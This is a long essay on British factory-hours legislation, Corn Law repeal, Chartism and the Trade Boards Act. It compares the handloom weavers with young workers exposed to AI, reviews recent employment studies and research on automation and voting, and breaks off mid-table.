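The movement for a ten-hour day united people who agreed on little else. Gash (1973), in *The Ten Hours Act and its Supporters*, lists Tory Anglicans, a Tory Methodist, a parson and several Liberal manufacturers among its leaders. According to the history blog richardjohnbr (2011), most of the founders were Tories and Anglicans from northern industrial towns who were hostile to parliamentary reform and to workers' organisations. Fielden, by contrast, supported votes for working men. The alliance could last because its members could support a limit on hours without settling that disagreement.

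Evangelicals wanted workers to have time for church, school and family. In Dundee, ministers of the Free Church of Scotland petitioned for the bill. When mill owners in the same church asked them to reconsider, the ministers replied, according to Hansard, that no school could give young women the home education they were missing. Tory landowners often saw protecting the poor as a duty of their rank, and some also resented the mill owners' new wealth. Fielden and a few other manufacturers thought shorter hours would do little harm to output.

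Most manufacturers disagreed. Their best-known argument came from Nassau Senior, who chaired the royal commission on the weavers. He imagined a mill with £100,000 of capital, sales of £115,000 a year and a working day of 23 half-hours:

1. Each half-hour produces £5,000 of the year's sales (£115,000 ÷ 23).
2. The first 20 half-hours replace the £100,000 of capital.
3. The next one pays £5,000 for wear on the mill and machines.
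4. The last two produce the whole profit, £10,000.

On this reasoning, a mill that closed an hour earlier would make no profit. But a mill that works an hour less also buys less cotton and wears out its machines more slowly, so its costs fall along with its sales. Senior's opinions were nevertheless very influential, according to the Peel Web.

Peel's objection was harder to answer. He told the Commons in 1847 that cutting two hours from a 12-hour day would reduce a worker's earnings by a sixth, and that this was like an income tax of 16%. Supporters replied that workers knew the risk. The MP for Rochdale had asked a meeting of working people whether they would accept lower wages in return for shorter hours, and they had said yes. According to Hansard, he admitted that Rochdale's voters disagreed, but said he represented the whole population and would support the bill.

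Some evidence suggested that pay need not fall so far. A Bolton spinner who had run his mill for 11 hours a day instead of 12 for a year said he lost only half an hour's output a day, and that better yarn and savings on gas and coal made up for the loss. This was one employer's account, and his workers had not chosen the experiment or its terms, but it suggests tired people had not been producing much in the twelfth hour.

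### Corn Law repeal and the charge of revenge

Manchester manufacturers led the campaign against the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, through the Anti-Corn Law League, founded in 1838. Weavers had demanded repeal since Peterloo, though some workers suspected that employers wanted cheap bread as an excuse to cut wages.

Peel took up repeal of the Corn Laws in late 1845, after blight had ruined much of Ireland's potato crop. In February 1846, 231 Tories voted against his bill, so it passed only with Whig and radical support, according to the Conservative historian Lord Lexden. *Ideology, party and interests in the British Parliament of 1841–47* (Schonhardt-Bailey, 2003) found that the Conservatives who followed Peel came from districts more favourable to free trade, while his Conservative opponents mostly represented farming areas. The Lords passed the bill on 25 June. That night, protectionist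 Tories joined Whigs and Irish MPs to defeat Peel's government on another measure, as the Journal of Liberal History's *Repeal of the Corn Laws* recounts.

Repealing the Corn Laws required no inspectors because customs officers only had to collect less, and by 1849 only a nominal duty remained. The remaining weavers stood to gain from cheaper bread, but not immediately, because bad harvests across Europe kept food expensive in 1847. Repeal also did not raise piece rates.

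A common explanation of the Ten Hours Act is that landowners voted for it to punish manufacturers for the repeal of the Corn Laws. The dates seem to fit. Fielden's bill failed in May 1846, a week after the Commons passed repeal, and succeeded the next year in the same Parliament. The protectionist leaders Lord George Bentinck and Benjamin Disraeli voted for it, while Peel and John Bright, a mill owner and a leader of the Anti-Corn Law League, voted against it.

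| Date | Question | For shorter hours | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 1844 | Reject 12 hours | 186 | 183 |
| 22 March 1844 | Accept ten hours | 181 | 188 |
| 13 May 1844 | Ashley's ten-hours clause | 159 | 297 |
| 22 May 1846 | Fielden's bill, second reading | 193 | 203 |
| 17 February 1847 | Fielden's bill, second reading | 195 | 87 |
| 3 May 1847 | Fielden's bill, third reading | 151 | 88 |

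The votes give the revenge theory only limited support. Between May 1846 and February 1847, the number of MPs voting for the bill rose by two, while the number voting against it fell by 116. If angry landowners had rushed to support the bill, the votes for it should have risen by more. Some may have replaced earlier supporters who stayed away, which the totals wouldn't show. But most of the change came from opponents who no longer voted.

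MPs had less reason to oppose the ten-hour bill in 1847 than they had under Peel, who was now out of office and could not ask them to save his government. His successor, Lord John Russell, supported the bill, although other ministers, including Labouchere, voted against it. A slump had also closed many mills or put them on short time, and a ten-hour limit cost an employer little while the mill was half idle. According to one member's figures in Hansard, 6,415 workers in Manchester had no work and another 3,059 worked only three days a week.

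Support for shorter hours was also older than repeal. According to Hansard, Ashley reminded the House in May 1844 that it had already made "three distinct declarations" in one session. Some people supported both causes. Russell did, and Ashley came to support repeal and gave up his Dorset seat because of it.

Resentment of manufacturers probably won the bill some votes. Friedrich Engels, in *The Ten Hours' Bill*, described landowners, bankers and merchants joining workers against the manufacturers whenever the ten-hours question came up. Engels disliked these allies and had reason to assume the worst of their motives. But he attributed their hostility to the rise of industry in general, which would explain the votes of 1844 as well as those of 1847.

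William Ferrand, a protectionist MP, instead accused mill owners of promising to support a ten-hour working day if their workers helped them fight the Corn Laws, and then breaking their word. Ferrand had opposed repeal and wanted to embarrass Bright's side, so his claim is weak evidence of a bargain.

### Why Fielden won on hours after losing on wages

Fielden had worked in his father's mill as a boy, and the family firm became one of the largest cotton manufacturers in the country. In 1826, according to the local news site AudlemOnline, he chaired a meeting of Lancashire manufacturers that tried to agree a minimum piece rate for handloom weavers. Three years later, according to the Calderdale Companion's *John Fielden*, the firm brought the power loom to the Calder valley. He showed much the same sympathy for textile workers when arguing about wages in 1835 and hours in 1847.

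The difference lay mainly in what he was asking for. A law on hours left masters free to decide what to pay, so MPs who opposed wage regulation could support it. Thomas Wakley, who had said that regulating wages could never help workers, voted for the ten-hour limit. Henry Marsland, the MP for Stockport, said that if wages fell after such a law and workers then asked for another to fix them, the House could not consistently refuse.

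Fielden's bill also applied only to women and young people aged 13 to 18. Many MPs thought the law should never interfere with grown men, whom they considered free to make their own bargains. Ralph Bernal, who supported the bill, admitted that it would limit men's hours too, but nobody had to vote for that openly. By contrast, most handloom weavers petitioning for a minimum wage were adults asking for a law on their own pay.

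Precedent also helped. Fielden counted nine factory Acts since 1802, each passed amid predictions of ruin, and pointed out that cotton consumption had risen from 109 million pounds in 1819 to 532 million in 1845. The trade might have grown even faster without the Acts, but this was still a better record than advocates of a minimum wage could offer, because Parliament had repealed the old wage laws in 1813 and the Spitalfields Acts in 1824.

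Factory workers were also harder to ignore. A woollen manufacturer told the House in May 1847 that factories employed 650,000 people. Ministers could treat handloom weaving as a trade that would soon disappear, but not factory work.

### The Ten Hours Act in practice

The Act limited women and young people to ten hours a day and 58 a week from May 1848, down from 12 and 69. Some employers soon got round it by using relays. The law of 1844 let them employ these workers at any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night, so they sent people home for part of the day and called them back later, which meant a mill could run for up to 15 hours.

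*Factory bill*, an online history of these Acts, explains that an inspector could see from the lights in the windows whether a mill was working, but could not tell how long each person had been there. In 1850 a court ruled that relays were legal. Parliament then limited women and young people to working between six in the morning and six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals. In return, Gash notes, employers got a longer working day of ten and a half hours and a longer week of 60. The new rule was much easier to enforce, since an inspector only had to check whether any women or young people were in the mill after six.

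No inspector could have done the same in thousands of weavers' cottages, and the Factory Acts did not require it. Labouchere read the House a letter from a clergyman in Ulster, whose parishioners earned between 2s 6d and 4s 6d for a web of linen that took nearly a week, and sat up three nights a week to finish their work. According to Hansard, he asked whether a factory, even at 12 hours a day, would not be a blessing to them. He was arguing against the bill, but his point was fair, because the people with the longest hours were outside the law.

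Shorter factory hours may have eased the competition from power looms only briefly. If the looms ran no faster, a cut from 69 hours to 58 would have reduced their output by 16%, but new looms could replace the lost hours within a few years. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, had reported that the number of power looms in his district had grown by 79,088, or more than half, in ten years. Weavers gained mostly through their families, when a wife or daughter came home from the mill two hours earlier.

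### Chartism

Many workers concluded that they would get better laws only when they could vote for the people who made them. In May 1838 a group of London artisans and radical MPs published the People's Charter, which gave Chartism its name. It had six demands:

1. a vote for every man aged 21 or over;
2. a secret ballot;
3. no property qualification for MPs;
4. pay for MPs;
5. constituencies of equal size;
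6. a new Parliament every year.

Weaving villages in Lancashire, Yorkshire and western Scotland were among Chartism's early strongholds. Weavers had seen the reformed Parliament reject their wage bill and tighten the Poor Law. Benjamin Rushton, a handloom weaver near Halifax, became one of Yorkshire's best-known Chartist speakers. But miners, craftsmen and factory workers joined too, and Chartism was never mainly a weavers' movement.

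| Year | Signatures on the petition | What the Commons did |
|---|---|---|
| 1839 | 1.3 million | Refused to consider it, 235 to 46 |
| 1842 | 3.3 million | Refused to hear the petitioners, 287 to 49 |
| 1848 | 5.7 million claimed, just under 2 million counted | Never voted on its demands |

The clerks who counted the names in 1848 found obviously forged signatures, including Queen Victoria's, and the press ridiculed the petition. Yet even the clerks' total was about twice the number of people who could vote.

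In November 1839 several thousand men, many armed, marched into Newport, in south Wales. Soldiers killed more than 20 of them. A court sentenced three leaders to death, but the government transported them instead. In the summer of 1842 wage cuts set off strikes across the industrial districts, and many strikers voted to stay out until the Charter became law. The authorities arrested more than a thousand people. In April 1848 the government deployed troops and tens of thousands of special constables in London for a Chartist meeting, and later that year jailed or transported many activists.

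Chartism's direct effects were small. It led the government to set up new police forces in Manchester, Bolton and Birmingham in 1839, which Chartists had not wanted. It may also have helped the Ten Hours Act pass. Ashley, who supported the bill, wrote in his diary that the bishops' support for it had converted "the hard mind of a Chartist Delegate", so he evidently hoped the Act would reconcile workers to the Church and the Lords. His diary is weaker evidence that fear of Chartists changed votes. The same Parliament that regulated factories was "far from approving" a wider franchise or a secret ballot, according to *Voting Patterns in the British House of Commons in the 1840s* (Aydelotte, 1963).

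The franchise reforms came later. In 1867 a Conservative government, competing with the Liberals for credit, gave the vote to most male householders in towns. About a third of men could then vote. A Liberal government extended the rule to the counties in 1884, raising the share to a little over half. Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and began paying MPs in 1911.

All of these changes matched demands in the Charter, but they came decades after it. Former Chartists helped organise the demonstrations of 1866 and 1867, so the movement probably contributed experienced people and a familiar programme, but competition between the parties explains the timing better. The vote came too late for cotton handloom weavers, since very few were left.

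### New work, organisation and votes

British workers' living standards rose more widely after about 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson think this required two changes. New technology, beginning with the railways, created tasks that only people could do, which raised the demand for labour. Workers also gained more power to claim a share of what they produced. The dates of these changes give some idea of what each contributed.

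Pay began to rise before most working men could vote and before the Trade Union Act of 1871 gave unions secure legal protection, so new work better explains how the rise started.

New work explains much less of the fall in hours. The cotton industry grew quickly throughout the 1830s and 1840s, but mills generally kept to a 12-hour day until Parliament stopped them. The Ten Hours Act also shows that organised workers could win a law without the vote, as long as enough people with votes took their side. After 1867 the economy, the unions and the franchise all grew together, so it is much harder to say which of them raised pay.

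### The Trade Boards Act of 1909

After half a century of growth, some trades were still very badly paid. Many of their workers were women who sewed clothes or finished lace at home for a piece rate, much as weavers had worked, and few belonged to a union. The National Anti-Sweating League, founded in 1906, campaigned for a legal minimum wage in these "sweated" trades. Its conference that year drew 341 delegates representing about two million organised workers.

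Winston Churchill, then President of the Board of Trade, took the bill through the Commons for the Liberal government, and few MPs opposed it. Churchill argued that, without a legal minimum wage, bad employers undercut good ones, an argument that masters around Bolton had made in 1808. The Act first covered tailoring, paper-box making, lace finishing and chain-making, which together employed about 200,000 people.

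Each trade had a board with equal numbers of employers and workers, plus independent members who could settle a disagreement. The board set a minimum hourly rate and could also set piece rates. If it set only an hourly rate, an employer who paid by the piece had to show that an ordinary worker could earn at least that much. Inspectors enforced the rates, and courts could fine employers who underpaid and order them to pay the missing wages.

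The boards closely resemble those that Sir Daniel Sandford proposed for handloom weavers in 1834, including the use of outsiders to break a deadlock. But British reformers are known to have studied and copied the wage boards that the Australian colony of Victoria created in 1896 after a campaign by its own anti-sweating league. The British boards probably resemble Sandford's because both addressed the same problem, undercutting that kept down homeworkers' pay. By 1909 Parliament had 76 years' experience of factory inspection, and many of the men who wanted a legal minimum wage could vote.

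## What carries over from the weavers to workers displaced by AI

The minimum rates of 1909 came almost fifty years after handloom weaving nearly vanished from the cotton trade. Acemoglu and Johnson use the weavers' losses to argue that workers today cannot count on sharing the gains from artificial intelligence.

### Tasks, hiring and power

Many economists have assumed that technology that raises output per worker will eventually raise wages. Acemoglu and Johnson call this the "productivity bandwagon" and explain how it can fail. Employers decide whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add, which can be far less than the average worker produces.

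In a hypothetical office, ten people process 1,000 insurance claims a week, and an eleventh would add another 100. New software lets the ten process 3,000 and leaves them only the unusual cases to check. Output per worker has tripled, but the office has less reason to hire because an eleventh person would now add only 20 claims a week.

Automation can still help workers if it makes a product so cheap that the industry, or a related one, hires more people for work that machines cannot yet do. Spinning machines did this for weavers in the late eighteenth century. Acemoglu and Johnson place more importance on technologies that create new tasks for people, as the railways did. They think extra hiring alone usually leaves labour with a smaller share of income, even when pay rises. In either case, workers may gain little if they cannot bargain or vote.

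AI could give people better information for difficult decisions. In Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers*, the economist David Autor describes health workers with no experience of lung ultrasound who obtained good images with an AI tool. AI could instead mainly replace workers and monitor those who remain, weakening their bargaining position.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that people choose between these uses, and that the harm in the early factories was also a choice. This is convincing for long hours and harsh discipline, which later laws changed without ruining the industry, but less so for the power loom itself, because they do not identify another machine manufacturers could have developed instead.

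### The case against generalising from one trade

The main reply is that wages eventually rose. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this, but they quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who wrote that by many estimates the rise took longer than an average working lifetime. They also compare four estimates of economy-wide real wage growth between 1770 and 1833, which range from 8% to 40%, or at most about half a per cent a year.

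The weavers' experience also doesn't represent the whole economy. Britain had no mass unemployment in these years, and employment grew in many industries. Coal miners in Northumberland earned about as much a day in 1822 as in 1800, before adjusting for price changes, while weavers' pay collapsed. The weavers' losses were therefore unusually large, though the miners' flat pay suggests that other workers were not gaining much either.

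Spinning is an even better reason for caution, because it belonged to the same industry as weaving and had the opposite result. After riots in 1779, cotton workers stopped resisting spinning machines because the growing trade soon gave displaced spinners other work, often at the loom. According to historians whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, many economists then expected every new machine to be as painless. They were wrong about the power loom, and anyone who now expects AI to repeat its history could be making the same mistake.

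The comparison could also be too hopeful, because weavers' children could find work in the mills. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Knowable Magazine that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level cognitive abilities, could do any cognitive task and leave few economic roles that only people could fill.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Displacement means losing work or pay because a machine or program now does the task. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether AI is causing it. The study followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using monthly records from the payroll company ADP. Its sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers in any month. It ranked occupations by how far a language model could do their tasks, then divided them into five groups.

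They compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end, while the others had 110:

89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. In July 2025 the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed group.

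The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into these jobs. Layoffs and resignations did not rise, and base pay did not diverge. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. A general slowdown in hiring does not easily explain this pattern.

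Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. The next table compares young workers' employment growth in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, after adjusting for other differences between those occupations. The ranges, calculated from the published standard errors, show the uncertainty in each estimate.

| Adjusted for | Gap in growth, percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
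| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and what remains is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young people in graduate occupations. But if AI replaces junior staff because it is good at what formal education teaches, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect.

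Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and that the recent gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. They describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

### Studies that find little change

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment instead. They used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to compare June to August 2026 with the previous four summers. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not actively looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there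 was still no significant increase in 2026.

Both studies could be right. If a graduate can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment falls in an occupation exposed to AI, but unemployment doesn't rise.

Evidence on unemployment across all ages is mixed. In March, Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in the answer, but it did report signs of slower hiring of young people. In November, Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations. People there were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs faster.

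AI is probably not the main reason finding work has become harder. In *Aggregate or Structural*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) attribute about half of the fall in job-finding rates since mid-2023 to workers whose occupations are less exposed to AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that lower employment among exposed young workers came mainly from fewer people moving directly into jobs from outside the workforce. Someone hired directly from college may never appear in unemployment figures, which could be why studies of the unemployed miss part of the change.

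Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a study with the Budget Lab at Yale, which found that the mix of jobs people do stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These results are good evidence against widespread job loss, but weaker evidence about workers aged 22 to 25. That group makes up under a tenth of ADP's sample, so even a large change among them barely affects the total.

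### What employers say about layoffs

Employers blame AI for far more job losses than these studies suggest. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives the firm's figures for January to November 2026. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21% of the total and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

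*Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows that announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41% over the same period, to 692,510. If AI was causing many more layoffs, other causes must have declined sharply. Some employers may also have started to cite AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A company may prefer telling investors that it is automating to admitting that it hired too many people or is losing customers.

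The stated reasons also change quickly. Cuts attributed to AI were more than sixteen times as high in November as in October, which probably reflects a few large announcements more than a sudden change in what AI could do. Some of the cuts are years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030.

Workers attribute far more job losses to AI than employers do. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers from the summer of 2026. About 3% thought they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. Of the roughly 160 million people working in the United States, 3% would be nearly five million, but employers have attributed only 214,218 job cuts to AI since 2023.

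Neither number measures displacement well. Workers may not know why they lost a job, and Challenger counts only cuts that employers announce. Unemployment insurance claims are better evidence of job loss, and *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses them to follow AI-related job loss in California. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, this research offers suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. But none of these sources can count people whom firms never hired.

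### Differences that affect politics

Weavers kept their work but their pay collapsed, because newcomers could still enter the trade. In occupations exposed to AI, pay has held up but entry has become harder. This pattern looks more like handloom weaving after 1833, when the trade shrank largely because few young people replaced the old weavers.

A mass campaign over wages is less likely now than it was among the weavers. A falling piece rate gave thousands of weavers the same complaint at the same time, whereas a graduate who gets no job offer has no employer to bargain with and no workmates to organise. People already in these jobs have less reason to demand higher pay, since theirs has not fallen.

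The table compares weavers with American workers because most of the evidence above is American. The last column is a judgement about the likely direction of each effect.

| | Handloom weavers | US workers exposed to AI | Likely political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Fewer than one man in ten before 1832 | Nearly all adult citizens | More influence on laws, less reason to riot |
| Unions | Illegal until 1824 | Legal, but only about one US worker in ten belongs to one | More bargaining power where unions exist |
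| Support without work | Parish relief or charity | Unemployment insurance, but rarely for first-time job seekers | Less hardship and unrest, except among new entrants |
| Speed of adoption | Power looms took 20 years to grow from 2,400 to 100,000 | Nearly half of workers used AI within about three years | Less time to adjust or organise |
| Occupations | One trade | Hundreds | More possible supporters, but no single demand |
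| Income and education | Well paid in 1806, very poor by 1830 | Better paid and more educated than average | More money and influence, perhaps less public sympathy |
| Location | Concentrated in a few textile districts | Spread across many states | Fewer mass protests, but some influence in many elections |

AI use has spread faster than its effects on jobs. Anthropic found that people use AI for only a fraction of the tasks it could do, so workers may have more time to respond than one would expect from the adoption figures. Exposure is also somewhat concentrated geographically. California accounted for 20% of the job cuts announced in 2026, well above its share of the US population.

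Income and education may do less than the table implies to help the workers who are losing the most. Anthropic found that exposed workers tend to be older than average, but the clearest employment losses are among people under 26, who have had little time to build savings or professional influence. They would benefit from the support of older colleagues, whose jobs have so far been safer.

### Six expectations to test

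The weavers' record suggests six expectations about the politics of AI and jobs. All six are inferences from British history, not findings about AI. In these expectations, a compensation demand is a call for workers' losses to be made good, for example through benefits, retraining or relief. A control demand is a call for a say in how a technology is used, how fast it spreads, or on what terms people work beside it. The weavers' legal minimum was a control demand, because it would have set a floor on what masters could pay people who competed with machines.

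1. Workers whose claims over pay or jobs fail will seek political power. Weavers turned to campaigns for the vote after Parliament refused them a minimum wage. Workers who can already vote might instead seek stronger union rights, seats on regulatory bodies or candidates of their own. It would count against this if they gave up after a refusal, or simply repeated the same request.

2. Displaced workers will win little without allies who have their own stake in the result. The ten-hours campaign succeeded with help from Tories, clergy and some manufacturers. A binding protection that displaced workers won alone would count against this expectation. A failed alliance would not, because allies may be necessary without being enough. Some masters supported a legal minimum in 1808, and it still failed.

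3. Workers who gain from the technology will split away from those who lose. The historical support for this is weak. Factory workers campaigned for shorter hours instead of better handloom rates, but they also joined weavers in Chartism, and some power-loom weavers took part in the riots of 1826. If senior staff who benefit from AI campaign or strike to protect junior jobs, the expectation is wrong.

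4. Governments will grant inquiries and compensation before control. Parliament investigated the weavers' distress repeatedly and never set a minimum. Its record on compensation is less clear, since the committee of 1811 firmly rejected public grants and most later relief came from ratepayers and charities. A law restricting how employers use AI would count against this if it came before any inquiry or new benefits.

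5. Reforms will reach later workers more than those first displaced. Most working men in towns could vote only after 1867, when cotton handloom weaving had almost gone. A measure that soon helped the young people shut out of jobs since 2022 would count against this. It may take many years to test properly.

6. Unrest will be greater where other jobs are scarce. Caprettini and Voth found a weaker link between threshing machines and riots near manufacturing towns, though they call that result suggestive. A fair test would compare places with similar exposure to AI. If protest were as common where jobs were plentiful as where they were scarce, the expectation would fail.

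## How workers threatened by automation vote and what they ask for

Few handloom weavers could vote, so historians judge their reaction to machinery by their petitions, strikes and riots. Most workers who face automation today can vote, and social scientists began studying how they vote when industrial robots spread through factories. These robots are programmable machines that do various tasks, such as welding, packing and assembly, without an operator. Research on AI is newer and relies more on surveys and parliamentary speeches than on election results.

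### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They first had to work out whom automation had affected. A person who lost a factory job to a robot and now drives a taxi would look unaffected to anyone who checked only their current occupation. Their measure of exposure therefore combined three things:

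1. the chance that a similar person in the same region would have worked in each occupation before robots spread;
2. how easily machines could do the work of each occupation;
3. how fast the person's country was adopting robots at the time.

People more exposed to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties. According to Bocconi University, where all three researchers worked, someone more exposed than 75% of the sample was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than someone more exposed than only 25%. That is a large gap, since average support was about 5%. Exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy. An earlier version of the study, *We Were The Robots* (2019), found that they felt less able to influence politics.

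The main weakness is that exposure is estimated from a person's characteristics, not from what happened to them. Two people of the same age, sex and education in the same region get the same score, even if one lost a job and the other was promoted. If less educated people were moving to the radical right for some other reason while robots spread, the method could wrongly attribute the shift to robots. The link remained after adjustments for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, threatened status and globalisation, which rules out some obvious alternatives.

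The voting data are also uncertain. The study used the European Social Survey, in which people report from memory how they voted, and *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* points out that the election may have been several years earlier.

### Robots and the American election of 2016

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots helped Donald Trump win the presidency. They compared 3,108 counties, using the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016. They calculated each local labour market's exposure by adding up the following figure for every industry:

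industry's share of local jobs × national rise in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry, 2011–2015

For example, if carmakers employed 10% of an area's workers and had added eight robots per 1,000 workers nationally, car making would contribute 0.8 to the area's score. A county a quarter of the way up the ranking scored 0.33, and one three quarters of the way up scored 0.99. The table shows how much more the Republican share rose in the higher-scoring county than in the lower-scoring one, according to four versions of the calculation.

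| Method | Extra Republican gain, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 1.3 |
| Adjusted for population, industry, trade and state | 0.4 |
| Same adjustments, with exposure predicted from the area's jobs in 1980 | 0.9 |
| Same adjustments, with exposure predicted from jobs in 1980 and robot use in Europe | 4.5, not statistically significant |

Frey and colleagues used jobs from 1980 because a recent local shock might have changed both the mix of industries and the vote, and an older mix could not reflect that shock. But places that made cars in 1980 may have had other reasons to turn to Trump in 2016. With all the adjustments, the European version predicts American exposure too poorly to be of much use.

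In the study's best-known result, Frey and colleagues estimate that if robot exposure had grown by 95% less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the Electoral College by 278 votes to 260. Her margin in Pennsylvania would have been 0.01% of the vote. This result depends on the estimate in the third row of the table. With the smaller estimate in the second row, only Michigan switches to Clinton, and Trump still wins by 290 to 248. The study is reasonable evidence that robots helped Trump, but weak evidence that they decided the election.

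The study also compares places rather than individuals, so it cannot show whether workers who lost jobs to robots changed their votes or their neighbours did. Frey and colleagues present the result as a modern counterpart to machine breaking by workers who had no vote. But a vote is harder to interpret than an attack on a loom, because a candidate stands for many policies at once.

### Whom voters blame

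Neither study shows that voters blamed robots. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who had no job, in which 35% gave technology as a reason they were not working and 32% gave jobs moving overseas. Respondents could choose several reasons, and many workers may not have known which one had put them out of work. Colantone told Bocconi University that people who lose from globalisation tend to vote like people who lose from automation.

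Parties can influence what workers blame for their losses. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, argue that radical-right parties have reason to link technological insecurity to issues they already campaign on, such as immigration, national decline and betrayal by elites. A worker who has lost out to a robot might then vote for less immigration without asking for limits on automation.

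The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran survey experiments that gave American workers information about automation's effects on jobs. The information persuaded them that automation threatened American jobs, but it barely changed their views on welfare, trade or immigration. This suggests that mistaken blame does not fully explain what workers want, and that awareness of automation will not necessarily produce demands for any particular policy. But reading about job losses affects people much less than living through them, so the experiments do not contradict the studies of robots and voting.

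Stanig told PsyPost he suspected that the decline of trade unions was also partly responsible for the turn to the right, but he was still collecting the data to test this.

### What people would lose besides pay

In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asks why many workers who lose income to machines have turned to right-wing populists, who often do not promise more generous benefits. These workers would seem to have good reason to vote for parties that do. Jacobs cites research by Jane Gingrich (2019), which found that generous welfare did not clearly soften this backlash. One possible reason is that benefits replace pay but not the purpose, company or standing that a job provides.

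The polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in June and July 2026, about 2,000 each in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Google DeepMind, an AI developer that employs Jacobs, supported the survey. The Indian sample came from an online panel and was far from typical of the country, since 77% had a degree.

Respondents with jobs rated the importance of different parts of their work, and Jacobs sorted them into four types by what they rated highest.

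| Type | What matters most | All | Denmark | India | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% | 19% | 15% | 32% | 38% |
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning, contributing to society | 33% | 30% | 35% | 34% | 34% |
| Community | Belonging and meeting people | 23% | 28% | 22% | 24% | 18% |
| Status-driven | Recognition from others | 17% | 22% | 27% | 10% | 11% |

The types were spread fairly evenly across income groups, and across office and manual work. But the sorting method makes pay look less important than it is. About a third of the 6,224 people in the table gave their top score to more than one category, and Jacobs assigned them to whichever of those categories fewer people rated so highly. Someone who gave full marks to both pay and purpose counted as intrinsic. The main finding still holds, because at least 61% of the 4,224 people with a single top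 category must have chosen something other than pay. Only 1,636 people counted as transactional in total.

The survey also asked how large a guaranteed income people would need to leave their jobs. Jacobs's model of the answer can be written as:

income needed = current pay + (non-monetary value of the job − non-monetary value of life without it)

Suppose someone earns £30,000 a year, and the purpose and companionship of the job are worth £3,000 a year more to them than what they would do instead. They would need £33,000 a year to leave willingly, so if AI took the job and the government replaced their full salary, they would still be the equivalent of £3,000 a year worse off.

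About 20% of workers refused to leave their jobs even for 120% of their salary, including 23% of intrinsic workers and 14% of transactional ones. But about 75% said they would leave for their full salary or less. By Jacobs's formula, most of these people valued life without the job at least as much as the job's non-monetary rewards. Income support could therefore satisfy more workers than the argument about lost meaning suggests, if it nearly replaced their pay. However, the offers were hypothetical, and people might feel differently about a job they had not chosen to leave.

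### Perceived threat, redistribution and party choice

Jacobs measured the threat from AI in two ways, asking respondents how likely AI was to replace their own job within ten years and, in separate questions, whether it would harm the quality and number of jobs in their industry. The next table shows how higher scores on each measure related to voting intentions in all four countries, and to support for redistribution in the UK, where the survey included it. "No clear link" means the result was not statistically significant.

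| Threat and outcome | Transactional | Intrinsic | Community | Status-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own job: right-wing or populist vote | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
| Own job: redistribution | No clear link | No clear link | More support | More support, weak evidence |
| Industry: right-wing or populist vote | No clear link | Less likely | No clear link | Less likely |
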